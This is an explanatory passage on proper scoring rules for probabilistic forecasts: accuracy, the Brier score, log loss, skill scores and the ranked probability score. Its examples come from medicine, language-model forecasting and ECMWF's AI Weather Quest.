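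Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also show that which of two models performs better can depend on how people set their thresholds. They compared a decision tree with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model. The tree had the lower expected loss with a fixed threshold of 50% (0.375 against 0.510), and also when users treated the probabilities as accurate and acted above their own c (0.231 against 0.328). But the naive Bayes model was better at ranking the cases from least to most likely. It had the lower expected loss (0.188 against 0.248) when users relied on that ranking and let their costs determine what share of the cases to act on. The rule "act when p exceeds c" is the best one only if the probabilities are calibrated. Flores and colleagues note that finding the best threshold for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

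### Whether accuracy is a "proper" score

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) describes strictly proper rules as encouraging forecasters to be careful and honest.

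Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who reports 70% has "yes" as the top answer, so their expected accuracy is 70%. Reporting 51% or 99% would give the same expected accuracy, while reporting 40% would change the top answer to "no" and lower it to 30%. No report can beat the honest probability, but any report with the same top answer does equally well, so accuracy is proper but not strictly proper.

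Some sources nevertheless call accuracy improper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, correct this claim and cite *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* as an example of it. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the essay has "improper" in its title but "not a strictly proper scoring rule" in its text. Brehmer and Gneiting agree with its broader argument that accuracy has serious limitations.

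Accuracy can also mean the share of cases classified correctly at a single decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues call this measure "semi-proper" at a threshold of 50%, meaning proper but not strictly so, and improper at any other threshold. In medicine, researchers often classify patients at a clinical threshold such as 10% and then count the correct classifications. A patient with a 30% risk is then classified as high-risk, which is correct only 30% of the time. A model that falsely reported a 5% risk would classify the same patient as low-risk and be correct 70% of the time, so the false report would improve its score.

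Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Of these, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model's probabilities implied. At a 10% threshold, the model classified 79% of the women correctly. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy at the same threshold fell. The corrected model caught more of the cancers but raised more false alarms, and accuracy counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer.

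Brehmer and Gneiting show that the average probability a model gave to the correct answer is an improper score, even though it may look like an easy way to use more of the information. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, an honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a report of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. A forecaster therefore does best by always claiming certainty, and the score is then the same as accuracy.

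### The Brier and logarithmic scores as averages over thresholds

An evaluator who doesn't know the users' thresholds can average the regret over many values of c instead of measuring it only at 1/2. Take a single question on which the model gives the event probability p, and imagine users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the event happens, the users with thresholds above p have failed to act, and each of them loses 1 − c. Their average regret is

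∫ (1 − c) dc, from p to 1 = (1 − p)² / 2

If the event doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below p have acted unnecessarily, and each of them loses c:

∫ c dc, from 0 to p = p² / 2

The Brier score for a yes/no question is the squared difference between the probability p of "yes" and the outcome, which is (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no. Averaging regret evenly over all thresholds therefore gives half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two when they state this result, although it appears at the end of their proof. The omission may come from a difference in conventions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues scale the two costs to add up to 2 instead of 1, which makes the average equal to the full Brier score. The factor does not change the ranking of models.

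The logarithmic score comes from the same calculation with unequal weights. If each threshold has a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), the two totals become

∫ (1 / c) dc, from p to 1 = −log p

∫ (1 / (1 − c)) dc, from 0 to p = −log(1 − p)

Log loss, also called the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is also a weighted total of the losses at all decision thresholds, where the weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 21 at 5% and about 101 at 1%. Log loss therefore depends much more than the Brier score on users who act on very small probabilities, or only when they are almost certain. It is a weighted total rather than an average because the weights grow without limit towards 0 and 1.

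Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Schervish that almost any proper score for yes/no forecasts corresponds to some weighting of decision thresholds. The score is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Accuracy puts all its weight on 50%, so it isn't strictly proper.

### The objection to averaging over all thresholds

The Brier score, for which lower is better, also ranks the two lymph-node tests in the wrong order, with 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the sensitive one. Assel and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that nobody should use the Brier score to decide whether a test or model is fit for clinical use. They object that the score depends on how common the disease is, which may have little to do with how harmful the two errors are. When a disease is rare but dangerous to miss, a test can get a good Brier score mainly by being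 right about the healthy majority.

In another of their examples, two models rank patients equally well, but one overestimates everyone's risk and the other underestimates it. The overestimating model had the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.154), although overtreatment is the safer mistake in this setting.

Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit*, which is calculated at a threshold that the user chooses:

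net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × c / (1 − c)

Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the share of patients with the disease minus R(c) / (1 − c), where R(c) is the regret at threshold c. Net benefit and regret therefore rank models in the same order at any single threshold.

Assel and colleagues object only to a particular use of the Brier score. They accept it as an overall measure of the quality of predictions and have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models. Their argument also counts against accuracy, because the Brier score of a test that reports only 0% or 100% equals its error rate, which is 14% for the specific test and 41% for the sensitive one.

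Flores and colleagues interpret the objection as one about thresholds. An even average includes users who would operate only if the chance of a spread were above 60% or 90%, and no sensible surgeon would wait for that. Their solution is to average only over a plausible range, from a to b. A user whose threshold is in that range will treat all probabilities below a alike, and likewise all those above b. The calculation therefore has four steps:

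1. Raise every probability below a to a, and lower every probability above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score.
3. Subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment.
4. Divide by 2(b − a) to get the average regret.

For thresholds from 5% to 20%, this gives an average regret of 0.080 for the specific test and 0.059 for the sensitive one. The sensitive test now ranks higher, as Assel and colleagues say it should.

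Flores and colleagues also repeated the original simulation comparing eight tests, models and constant policies, and found that the bounded score ranked them in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. This is weaker evidence than the hand calculation, because their simulation doesn't seem to match the original. In their version, an underestimating model gets a better Brier score (0.15) than a well-calibrated model with the same ranking ability (0.17), which shouldn't be possible. However, Assel and colleagues' published net benefits imply that the overestimating model has less regret than the underestimating one at 5%, 10% and 20%. A correct bounded score would therefore probably agree with their results on those two models too.

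Limiting the range of thresholds can change which model a hospital should choose. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but the recommended risk threshold varies between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models for this decision, one of which they had adapted to a threshold of 2%. The adapted model had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the lowest regret for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%.

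*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) responds to the same criticism by giving more weight to clinically relevant thresholds instead of excluding the rest. Flores and colleagues prefer fixed limits because a doctor can specify the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds more easily than the shape of a weighting curve.

Both replies concede that the ordinary Brier score can mislead someone with a particular decision to make. Regret or net benefit at the decision threshold is a better measure if that threshold is known, and the bounded average is better if only a range is known. The developer of a general-purpose model usually knows neither, so weighting all thresholds equally is a reasonable assumption. The bounded average can't replace the ordinary Brier score in that case because it is not strictly proper. With limits of 5% and 20%, a model that reports 20% for a patient whose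 true risk is 90% scores the same as if it had reported 90%, so a user with a threshold of 50% would learn very little from its score.

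## The Brier and logarithmic scores

The two most common strictly proper scores are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, and the logarithmic score, or log loss, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. On a yes/no question, both change whenever the probability changes, even if the top answer stays the same. Forecasting the true probabilities gives the best expected score under both, but their penalties for departing from those probabilities differ greatly in size.

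### Formulas for two options and for many

For a yes/no question, these are the formulas already used for the averages over thresholds, written with p for the probability of "yes" and y for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no):

Brier score = (p − y)²

log loss = −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

An evaluator averages either score over all the questions, and lower is better. The natural logarithm gives log loss in units called nats. Some reports use base 2 and give the result in bits, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

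With more than two options, let pₖ be the probability of option k, and let yₖ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other. Then

Brier score = (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²

log loss = −ln(probability of the correct option)

The two four-option forecasts from the start of the report, which accuracy could not tell apart, get these scores:

| Forecast for A, B, C, D | Brier, A correct | Brier, B correct | Log loss, A correct | Log loss, B correct |
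|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 15%, 10% | 0.515 | 0.615 | 0.916 | 1.050 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.001 | 1.921 | 0.030 | 4.605 |
| 25% each | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

The cautious forecast scores better than blind guessing even when its top answer is wrong. The confident forecast scores far better than the cautious one when its top answer is right, but far worse when it is wrong.

The Brier formulas give different scores on yes/no questions. The sum counts the same gap twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so it is exactly double the single-square form, (p − y)². *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses the sum, which runs from 0 to 2. In its example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. In the single-square form, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21. A reader who mistook the 0.19 for a single-square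 score would compare it with 0.21 and think the forecasts barely better than the constant one. Valdenegro-Toro uses a third version, which divides the sum by the number of options. It equals the single-square form for two options and is a quarter of the sum for four.

Both versions rank models the same way on a test where every question has the same number of options, but figures from different reports are easy to misread because the reports may use different versions. Yes/no scores below use the single square, and scores for three or more options use the sum.

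### Why an honest forecast has the best expected score

Suppose "yes" has a true chance of q and the forecaster reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Any report that differs from the true probability therefore has a worse expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

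For log loss, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

(p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so reporting p = q is again the only way to minimize the expected loss.

Some sensible-looking measures of distance don't work. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of the absolute error |p − y|. Its expected value is linear in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless q is one half.

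The proof assumes that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) points out that the scores are no longer proper for someone who cares about their rank. A leaderboard that rewards only first place could therefore encourage exaggeration even if it used a strictly proper score. Risk-averse people also have a reason to report probabilities closer to an even spread than they believe. In Bickel's calculations, the shift reached about 20 percentage points when the stakes were large relative to a person's tolerance for risk, but stayed below 4 points when that tolerance was ten times greater.

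### The scores of models A, B and C

Models A, B and C each answered eight of ten yes/no questions correctly. A gave 80% confidence on every question, B gave 99% on every question, and C gave 100% on half the questions and 60% on the rest. The last row shows a forecaster who always gives 50%.

| Model | Argmax accuracy | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
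| B | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| C | 80% | 0.120 | 0.337 |
| Always 50% | – | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Both scores rank C first, A second and B third, the same order as ranking them by the time their users lost in the checking example. B does better than the constant 50%, the forecast of someone who knows nothing, on the Brier score but worse on log loss.

The two scores rank B differently because log loss penalizes its two errors much more heavily. Under the Brier score, each of B's eight right answers gains 0.25 over the constant forecast and each error loses 0.73, so B finishes ahead, with total gains of 2.00 and total losses of 1.46. Under log loss, each right answer gains 0.68 but each error loses 3.91, so B finishes behind, with total gains of 5.5 and total losses of 7.8. With eight answers out of ten right, B would have needed a stated confidence below about 96% to beat the constant forecast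 on log loss.

Total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the whole set of correct answers. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of the ten correct answers, assuming the questions are independent. It is about 3.5% for C, 0.7% for A, 1 in 1,000 for the constant forecast and 1 in 11,000 for B. B has a worse log loss than the constant forecast because it gave the whole set less than a tenth of the probability that the constant forecast did.

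### Near-certain errors and the problem of zeros

On a yes/no question, the Brier score can never exceed 1. Raising the probability of a wrong answer from 99% to 99.99% adds only 0.02 to the score but doubles the log loss, from 4.6 to 9.2. At 100%, the log loss is infinite. If C had got one of its "certain" answers wrong, its Brier score would have risen from 0.12 to 0.22, still better than always forecasting 50%, but its average log loss would have become infinite. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* notes that one such error makes the average infinite no matter how accurate the other predictions were.

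The severity of log loss can be useful when rare events matter. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and a model puts it at 0.01%. Compared with a forecast of 1%, this error raises the expected Brier score by only about 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.0100, which would be almost impossible to detect in a test of realistic size. It raises expected log loss by about 65%, from 0.056 to 0.092, because log loss gives heavy weight to users who act on very small probabilities.

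Evaluators usually avoid infinite scores by *clipping*, which raises any probability below a small limit to that limit and lowers probabilities near one in the same way. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so no forecast could lose more than 6.9 nats. They acknowledge that clipping reduces the penalty for overconfidence. It also gives forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a billion the same score.

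The clipping limit can noticeably affect the average log loss. On a test of 100 questions, one wrong answer given with complete certainty adds 0.069 to the average if the limit is 0.001, and 0.138 if it is 0.000001. A log loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the limit.

Zeros are especially common when the probabilities come from answer frequencies. If a model has a 10% chance of giving the correct answer, that answer will be missing from about 35% of batches of ten attempts. The estimated probability will then be zero and the log loss infinite, even though the true probability is not zero.

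### Scoring a model from its answers alone

The Brier score stays finite in these cases, but calculating it from answer frequencies biases it upward. For a yes/no question attempted n times, sampling noise adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected score, where p is the model's probability of answering yes. If p is 70% and n is 10, the score is 0.021 too high on average.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, use a method that removes this bias and needs only two attempts per question. They developed it for a language model that generates several tokens at once, which can produce text but can't report how likely the text was. Expanding the squares in the multi-option formula gives

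Brier score = 1 − 2 × (probability of the correct option) + (sum of all the squared probabilities)

The sum of the squared probabilities is also the chance that two independent answers from the model will match. An evaluator can therefore ask each question twice, in separate sessions, and score the pair of answers as follows:

- 0 if at least one answer is correct
- 1 if both are wrong and they differ
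- 2 if both are wrong and they match

Suppose a model assigns 50% to the correct option and 30% and 20% to two wrong ones. Two answers sampled independently from it will both be wrong but different 12% of the time, and both be wrong and the same 13% of the time. The expected score is 0.12 + 2 × 0.13 = 0.38, which is the model's Brier score. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but the average over a long test converges on the model's average Brier score. The rule gives no penalty if either answer is right, but it doubles the penalty for repeating a mistake, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets the worst possible score.

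Shao and colleagues applied this to sequences of one, two, three and four tokens and took the geometric mean of the results to get a single score, BrierLM, which is reversed so that higher is better. They calculated it throughout the training of conventional language models, where log loss was also available, and the two measures ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of −0.991). Valdenegro-Toro warns that metrics built from geometric means are often improper. BrierLM avoids this problem as long as all four averages are positive, because the true distribution gives the best expected value for each of them.

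The two-answer method would also work for closed models that return only text, provided the evaluator can tell when two answers are the same. It scores how the model's answers are distributed at the chosen temperature, which may differ from the model's stated confidence.

### Whether the wrong options should count

Log loss uses only the probability of the correct option, a property called *locality*. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability. In the earlier example of a model that gives the correct option 40%, the Brier score is 0.48 if each of the other three options gets 20%, but 0.72 if one of them gets all of the remaining 60%. The log loss is 0.916 either way.

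Bickel argues for locality partly on grounds of fairness. Under the Brier score, a forecaster can give the correct option a higher probability than another forecaster does and still get a worse score. For example, 60% on the correct option and 40% on one wrong option scores 0.32, which is worse than the 0.27 for 55% on the correct option and 15% on each of the three others. Log loss is the only proper score for three or more options that never does this. It also corresponds to the standard Bayesian method of weighing forecasters by the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcome, as in the calculation for A, B and C above.

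Bickel tested how much the treatment of wrong options matters, using five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four options on each of 15 questions. On one question, 28% of the class would have been part of a pair in which the student who gave the correct answer a higher probability got no better a Brier score than the other. But over the whole exam, the Brier and logarithmic scores ranked the students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, how a score treats wrong options will probably matter much less than how it treats near-certain errors.

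Brier's arguments for his score apply equally to log loss and any other strictly proper score. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. He noted that his score encourages a forecaster with no skill to give the long-run frequencies, instead of naming the most common outcome every time, which is what accuracy rewards.

According to Bickel, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1998 that reporting p when the truth is q should be penalized as much as reporting q when the truth is p, and proved that only the Brier score (up to rescaling) meets this condition. Its expected penalty is (p − q)² in both cases. Under log loss, reporting 1% when the truth is 10% carries an expected penalty of 0.145 nats, about twice the penalty for the opposite mistake (0.071). Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. Someone testing for rare dangers may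 well want a score that penalizes understating a risk more than overstating it.

*Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* calls log loss in a sense the gold standard because of its link to maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting statistical models. But it says the Brier score is more common in practice because it is easier to interpret and to split into components such as calibration. *Proper Scoring Rules* leaves open what the best reasons are for using anything other than log loss. Gneiting and Raftery don't recommend a single score and suggest choosing one to suit the problem.

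A general report on a model should probably include both the Brier score and log loss, because a large disagreement between them suggests that the model gave some wrong answers nearly 100% probability. If an evaluator can publish only one, the Brier score is better when the probabilities are coarse or come from a few repeated answers, and log loss is better when the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters.

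### When a wrong top answer gets the better score

Some researchers object that both scores can prefer a forecast whose top answer is wrong to one whose top answer is right. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, give an example with three options, of which the second is correct:

| Forecast | Top answer | Brier score | Log loss |
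|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% | Right | 0.653 | 1.079 |
| 51%, 49%, 0% | Wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 |

"Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks" argues that a prediction whose top answer is correct should always score better than one whose top answer is wrong, and calls a score with this property *superior*. The paper adds a fixed penalty for wrong top answers to the Brier and logarithmic scores, producing the Penalized Brier Score and Penalized Logarithmic Loss. In its experiments, the penalised scores selected models with better F1 scores, a measure of how well the top answers match the true classes, than the unpenalised scores did.

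The example depends on judging each forecast by a single outcome, and the first forecaster was lucky while the second was unlucky. The second still gets a better ordinary score because it gave the truth a higher probability. If both forecasts are calibrated and each applies to a hundred similar questions, the top answer of the nearly even forecast will be right about 34 times and that of the other about 51 times. The second forecaster will also correctly rule out one option every time. Over many questions, the more informative forecasts therefore have higher accuracy as well.

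The objection also applies only to questions with three or more options. In *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026), one of the original researchers worked out how large the penalty has to be. With K options, the worst Brier score for a right top answer is (K − 1)/K, which comes from spreading the probability evenly. The best score for a wrong top answer approaches 1/2, when the forecast is almost tied between the correct option and one other. The penalty must therefore exceed

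(K − 1)/K − 1/2

The smallest penalty needed is zero for two options, because a right answer never scores worse than a wrong one even without a penalty. For three options it is 1/6. The 2024 paper used a penalty of (K − 1)/K, which is 4 times as large as necessary for three options and 2.11 times for twenty. The released software increased the excess by a factor of tens to hundreds because it combined a penalty designed for the summed Brier score with the version that divides by the number of options.

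An oversized penalty matters because of what the penalty measures. Averaged over a test, it equals a constant times the error rate, so

average penalised score = average Brier score + penalty × (1 − accuracy)

As the penalty grows, the score comes closer to just counting errors, so it isn't surprising that it agrees better with F1, which also depends only on the top answers.

The penalised score remains strictly proper if a fixed rule picks one of the tied options as the top answer. But the released software counts a tie as correct whenever the right option is among those tied. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25% could then report 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% and be counted as correct if either of the first two options were right. This would cut the expected penalty by more than half and barely worsen the Brier score, so honest reporting would no longer give the best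 expected score.

Ahmadian's 2026 experiments don't establish that the penalty helps choose better models. Average F1 rose with the size of the penalty in four settings with ten classes, but the rise could not be distinguished from noise, and a fifth setting with 47 classes did not show the pattern. Ahmadian also stresses that superiority is a guarantee about individual predictions, not about which model has the better average. A reader who cares about both probabilities and top answers can learn more from separate Brier and accuracy scores than from a weighted sum of the two.

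### Training models on different proper scores

Strictly proper scores all have the same ideal forecast, but no real model reaches it. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of score changes how a model falls short. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events and tested them on 965 others. Each copy was given only articles published before a cutoff date, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. Training rewarded each copy according to one of five strictly proper scores.

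The three scores besides the Brier and logarithmic scores were the spherical score and two weighted averages over decision thresholds, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of squared probabilities. Beta(2,8) gives most of its weight to low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) gives most of its weight to thresholds near 50%.

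| Training score | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the original. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the log-trained model had the best log loss, though by tiny margins.

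Beta(8,8) is the closest of the five to accuracy, which puts all of its weight on the 50% threshold. Beta(8,8) puts only about a hundred-thousandth as much weight on a 5% threshold as on a 50% one, so it barely rewards a model for distinguishing a 2% chance from an 8% chance. The model trained on it had about twice the calibration error of the model trained on the log score and was only slightly better calibrated than the original.

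Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less systematic bias, more relevant information or less random variation. The Brier-trained model gained the most from relevant information, while the log-trained model had the least random variation. Two models with nearly equal Brier scores can therefore suit different uses. The researchers suggest that a model with less random variation may be better for someone who acts on single forecasts, and one with more relevant information may be better for ranking cases.

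The study used one base model, one dataset and, for most of the comparison, one training run per score. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied, but the contrast between information and random variation remained. The models' average response length also differed about sevenfold, so the training score was not the only difference between them.

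### Comparing scores across question sets

The best Brier score in that study, 0.165, is not directly comparable with the 0.015 that the probabilistic version of Finley's tornado forecasts would have achieved. Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of the occasions he covered, so anyone who gave a probability of 1.8% every time would have scored 0.018. Raw scores depend heavily on how predictable the questions are. It follows from the proof of propriety that even a perfectly honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

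A *skill score* restates a score as an improvement over a named reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = (reference score − model's score) / (reference score − perfect score)

A perfect Brier score or log loss is zero, so the skill score simplifies to 1 − (model's score / reference score). A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the reference has a skill of 0, and a forecast worse than the reference has a negative skill. With a constant 50% forecast as the reference, models A, B and C have Brier skills of 0.36, 0.22 and 0.52, and log loss skills of 0.28, −0.34 and 0.51.

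For the news questions, a natural reference forecast gives every question a probability of 27%, the share of "yes" answers in the training set. This forecast would have scored 0.204 on the test. Measured against it, the original model has a skill of about 0.09 and the Brier-trained model 0.19, so lowering the raw score from 0.186 to 0.165 more than doubled the improvement over the reference. The tornado forecasts have a skill of 0.14 against the constant 1.8% forecast. That is lower than the Brier-trained model's skill, even though the tornado forecasts' raw score is less than a tenth as large.

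Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the outcomes affect the reference score as well as the model's. The problem is worst when an evaluator calculates skill for each question separately and then averages the results. Suppose the reference forecast is 10% and a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. The reference's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it gives errors much more weight when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster would maximize their expected skill score by reporting about 0.5%.

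Averaging the raw scores before dividing by the reference forecast's average score largely removes the incentive to misreport. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting then becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. On yes/no questions, a constant reference forecast of 50% removes the incentive entirely because it gets the same score whichever answer is correct, but it is far too easy to beat when most answers are "no".

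Even a carefully calculated skill score doesn't make different tests fully comparable, because it adjusts for how often events happen but not for how predictable they are. The gap between 0.19 and 0.14 doesn't show that the language model was a better forecaster than Finley, since tornadoes may have been harder to predict with the information available in 1884.

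## The ranked probability score for ordered outcomes

The Brier and logarithmic scores ignore any order among the possible answers. That suits a question about who wrote a novel, but many outcomes lie on a scale. If a patient's reaction to a drug turns out to be severe, predicting "moderate" was a smaller error than predicting "none". Yet a forecaster who swaps the probabilities of "moderate" and "none" gets the same Brier score and the same log loss. Constantinou and Fenton's *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting* contrasts a lottery with a temperature forecast. If the winning lottery number is 10, a guess of 9 is no better than a guess of 49, but if tomorrow's temperature is 10 degrees, a forecast of 9 is much better than a forecast of 49.

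### Scoring cumulative probabilities

The *ranked probability score* (RPS), which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, takes order into account by using cumulative probabilities. Number the levels from 1 to K. Let Fₖ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at level k or below, and let Oₖ be 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. Then

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … , up to level K − 1

The last level drops out because both F and O are always 1 there. Lower scores are better.

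Suppose there are five levels of severity and the truth is level 4. Two models give these forecasts:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, probability | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model Y, probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model X, cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Model Y, cumulative | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome, cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
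| Model X, squared gap | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Model Y, squared gap | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y both have a wrong top answer, a Brier score of 0.74 and a log loss of 1.204. But X put all its probability within one level of the truth and has an RPS of 0.25, while Y put 70% on the two mildest levels and has an RPS of 1.14.

Some researchers divide the total by K − 1, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) does. Dividing this way would make these scores 0.0625 and 0.285. As with the Brier score, a reader needs to know which version a report uses.

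Each term in the sum is the Brier score for the yes/no question of whether the outcome will be at level k or below. Honest probabilities give the best expected score on each of these questions, and these probabilities together determine the probability of every level, so the RPS is strictly proper. With only two levels there is one question, so the RPS equals the single-square Brier score, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes.

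The yes/no Brier score is twice a user's average regret when decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The RPS adds up the Brier scores for every cutoff on the scale, so it suits an evaluator who doesn't know whether users will act on anything worse than level 1 or only on level 5. It gives every cutoff equal weight, so it penalizes confusing levels 1 and 2 as much as confusing levels 4 and 5. An evaluator who cares more about the top of the scale can give the higher cutoffs more weight, and the score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive.

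### The continuous version

For a forecast of a number, such as a temperature, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, and O(x) is 1 if the actual value was x or less and 0 otherwise. The result is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If a forecast gives a single value with certainty, its CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 18°C on a day that reaches 21°C scores 3 degrees. A forecast that gives 50% each to 18°C and 22°C scores 1 degree on the same day.

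Both scores have a second form that is easier to use with samples:

score = average distance from forecast to outcome − ½ × average distance between two independent draws from the forecast

For model X above, the average distance to level 4 is 0.7 and the average distance between two draws is 0.9, so the score is again 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. Weather forecasters usually need this form because their forecasts come as an *ensemble*, a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. A small ensemble gets too high a score if the calculation also compares each run with itself. Comparing only different runs removes this bias if the runs are independent. The same calculation would work for a language model that gives a rating several times in separate sessions.

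The CRPS is a standard measure for AI weather models. Google DeepMind used it to compare its GenCast model with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF also trains its own AI ensemble to minimise a version of the CRPS.

### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF also runs a public competition, the AI Weather Quest, for weather forecasts three to four weeks ahead. ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) require teams to submit forecasts every week for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. The three original variables are temperature, air pressure and precipitation. For each point on a global grid, a team divides its probability among five ranges, from the lowest fifth to the highest fifth of past values for that time of year.

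Someone who knows only the local climate would give each range 20%. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* uses this forecast as the reference for a skill score based on the RPS. Good scores at this lead time are only slightly above zero, because even a good forecast can shift the odds only a little. Suppose the true probabilities for one week are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, from coldest to warmest, and a model reports them exactly. Its expected RPS is 0.735, against 0.800 for the climate forecast, which gives a skill of about 0.08. Its top answer will be wrong 70% of the time. A model that always gave the warmest range 100% would have a long-run skill of about −1.5.

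In the Quest's early testing period, forum user Peng_Lu found a bug in the scoring software by trying a similar extreme forecast. Peng_Lu reported in *Question about RPSS Evaluation* that putting all the probability on the warmest fifth everywhere got the same score as putting it all on the coldest. An organiser traced the problem to the line that squared the cumulative gaps and replaced it. The two forecasts then scored −1.19 and −1.62. The organiser had regularly checked the scores of physics-based forecasts without noticing anything wrong, so it is worth testing scoring code on forecasts whose correct ranking is obvious.

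To score a whole season, ECMWF adds up the RPS over all weeks and grid points, weighting each point by its area, and then divides by the reference total. This largely avoids the incentive to misreport that arises when an evaluator averages separate skill scores. That incentive could be large here, because the climate forecast's RPS is 1.2 when the outcome falls in an extreme fifth but only 0.4 when it falls in the middle one.

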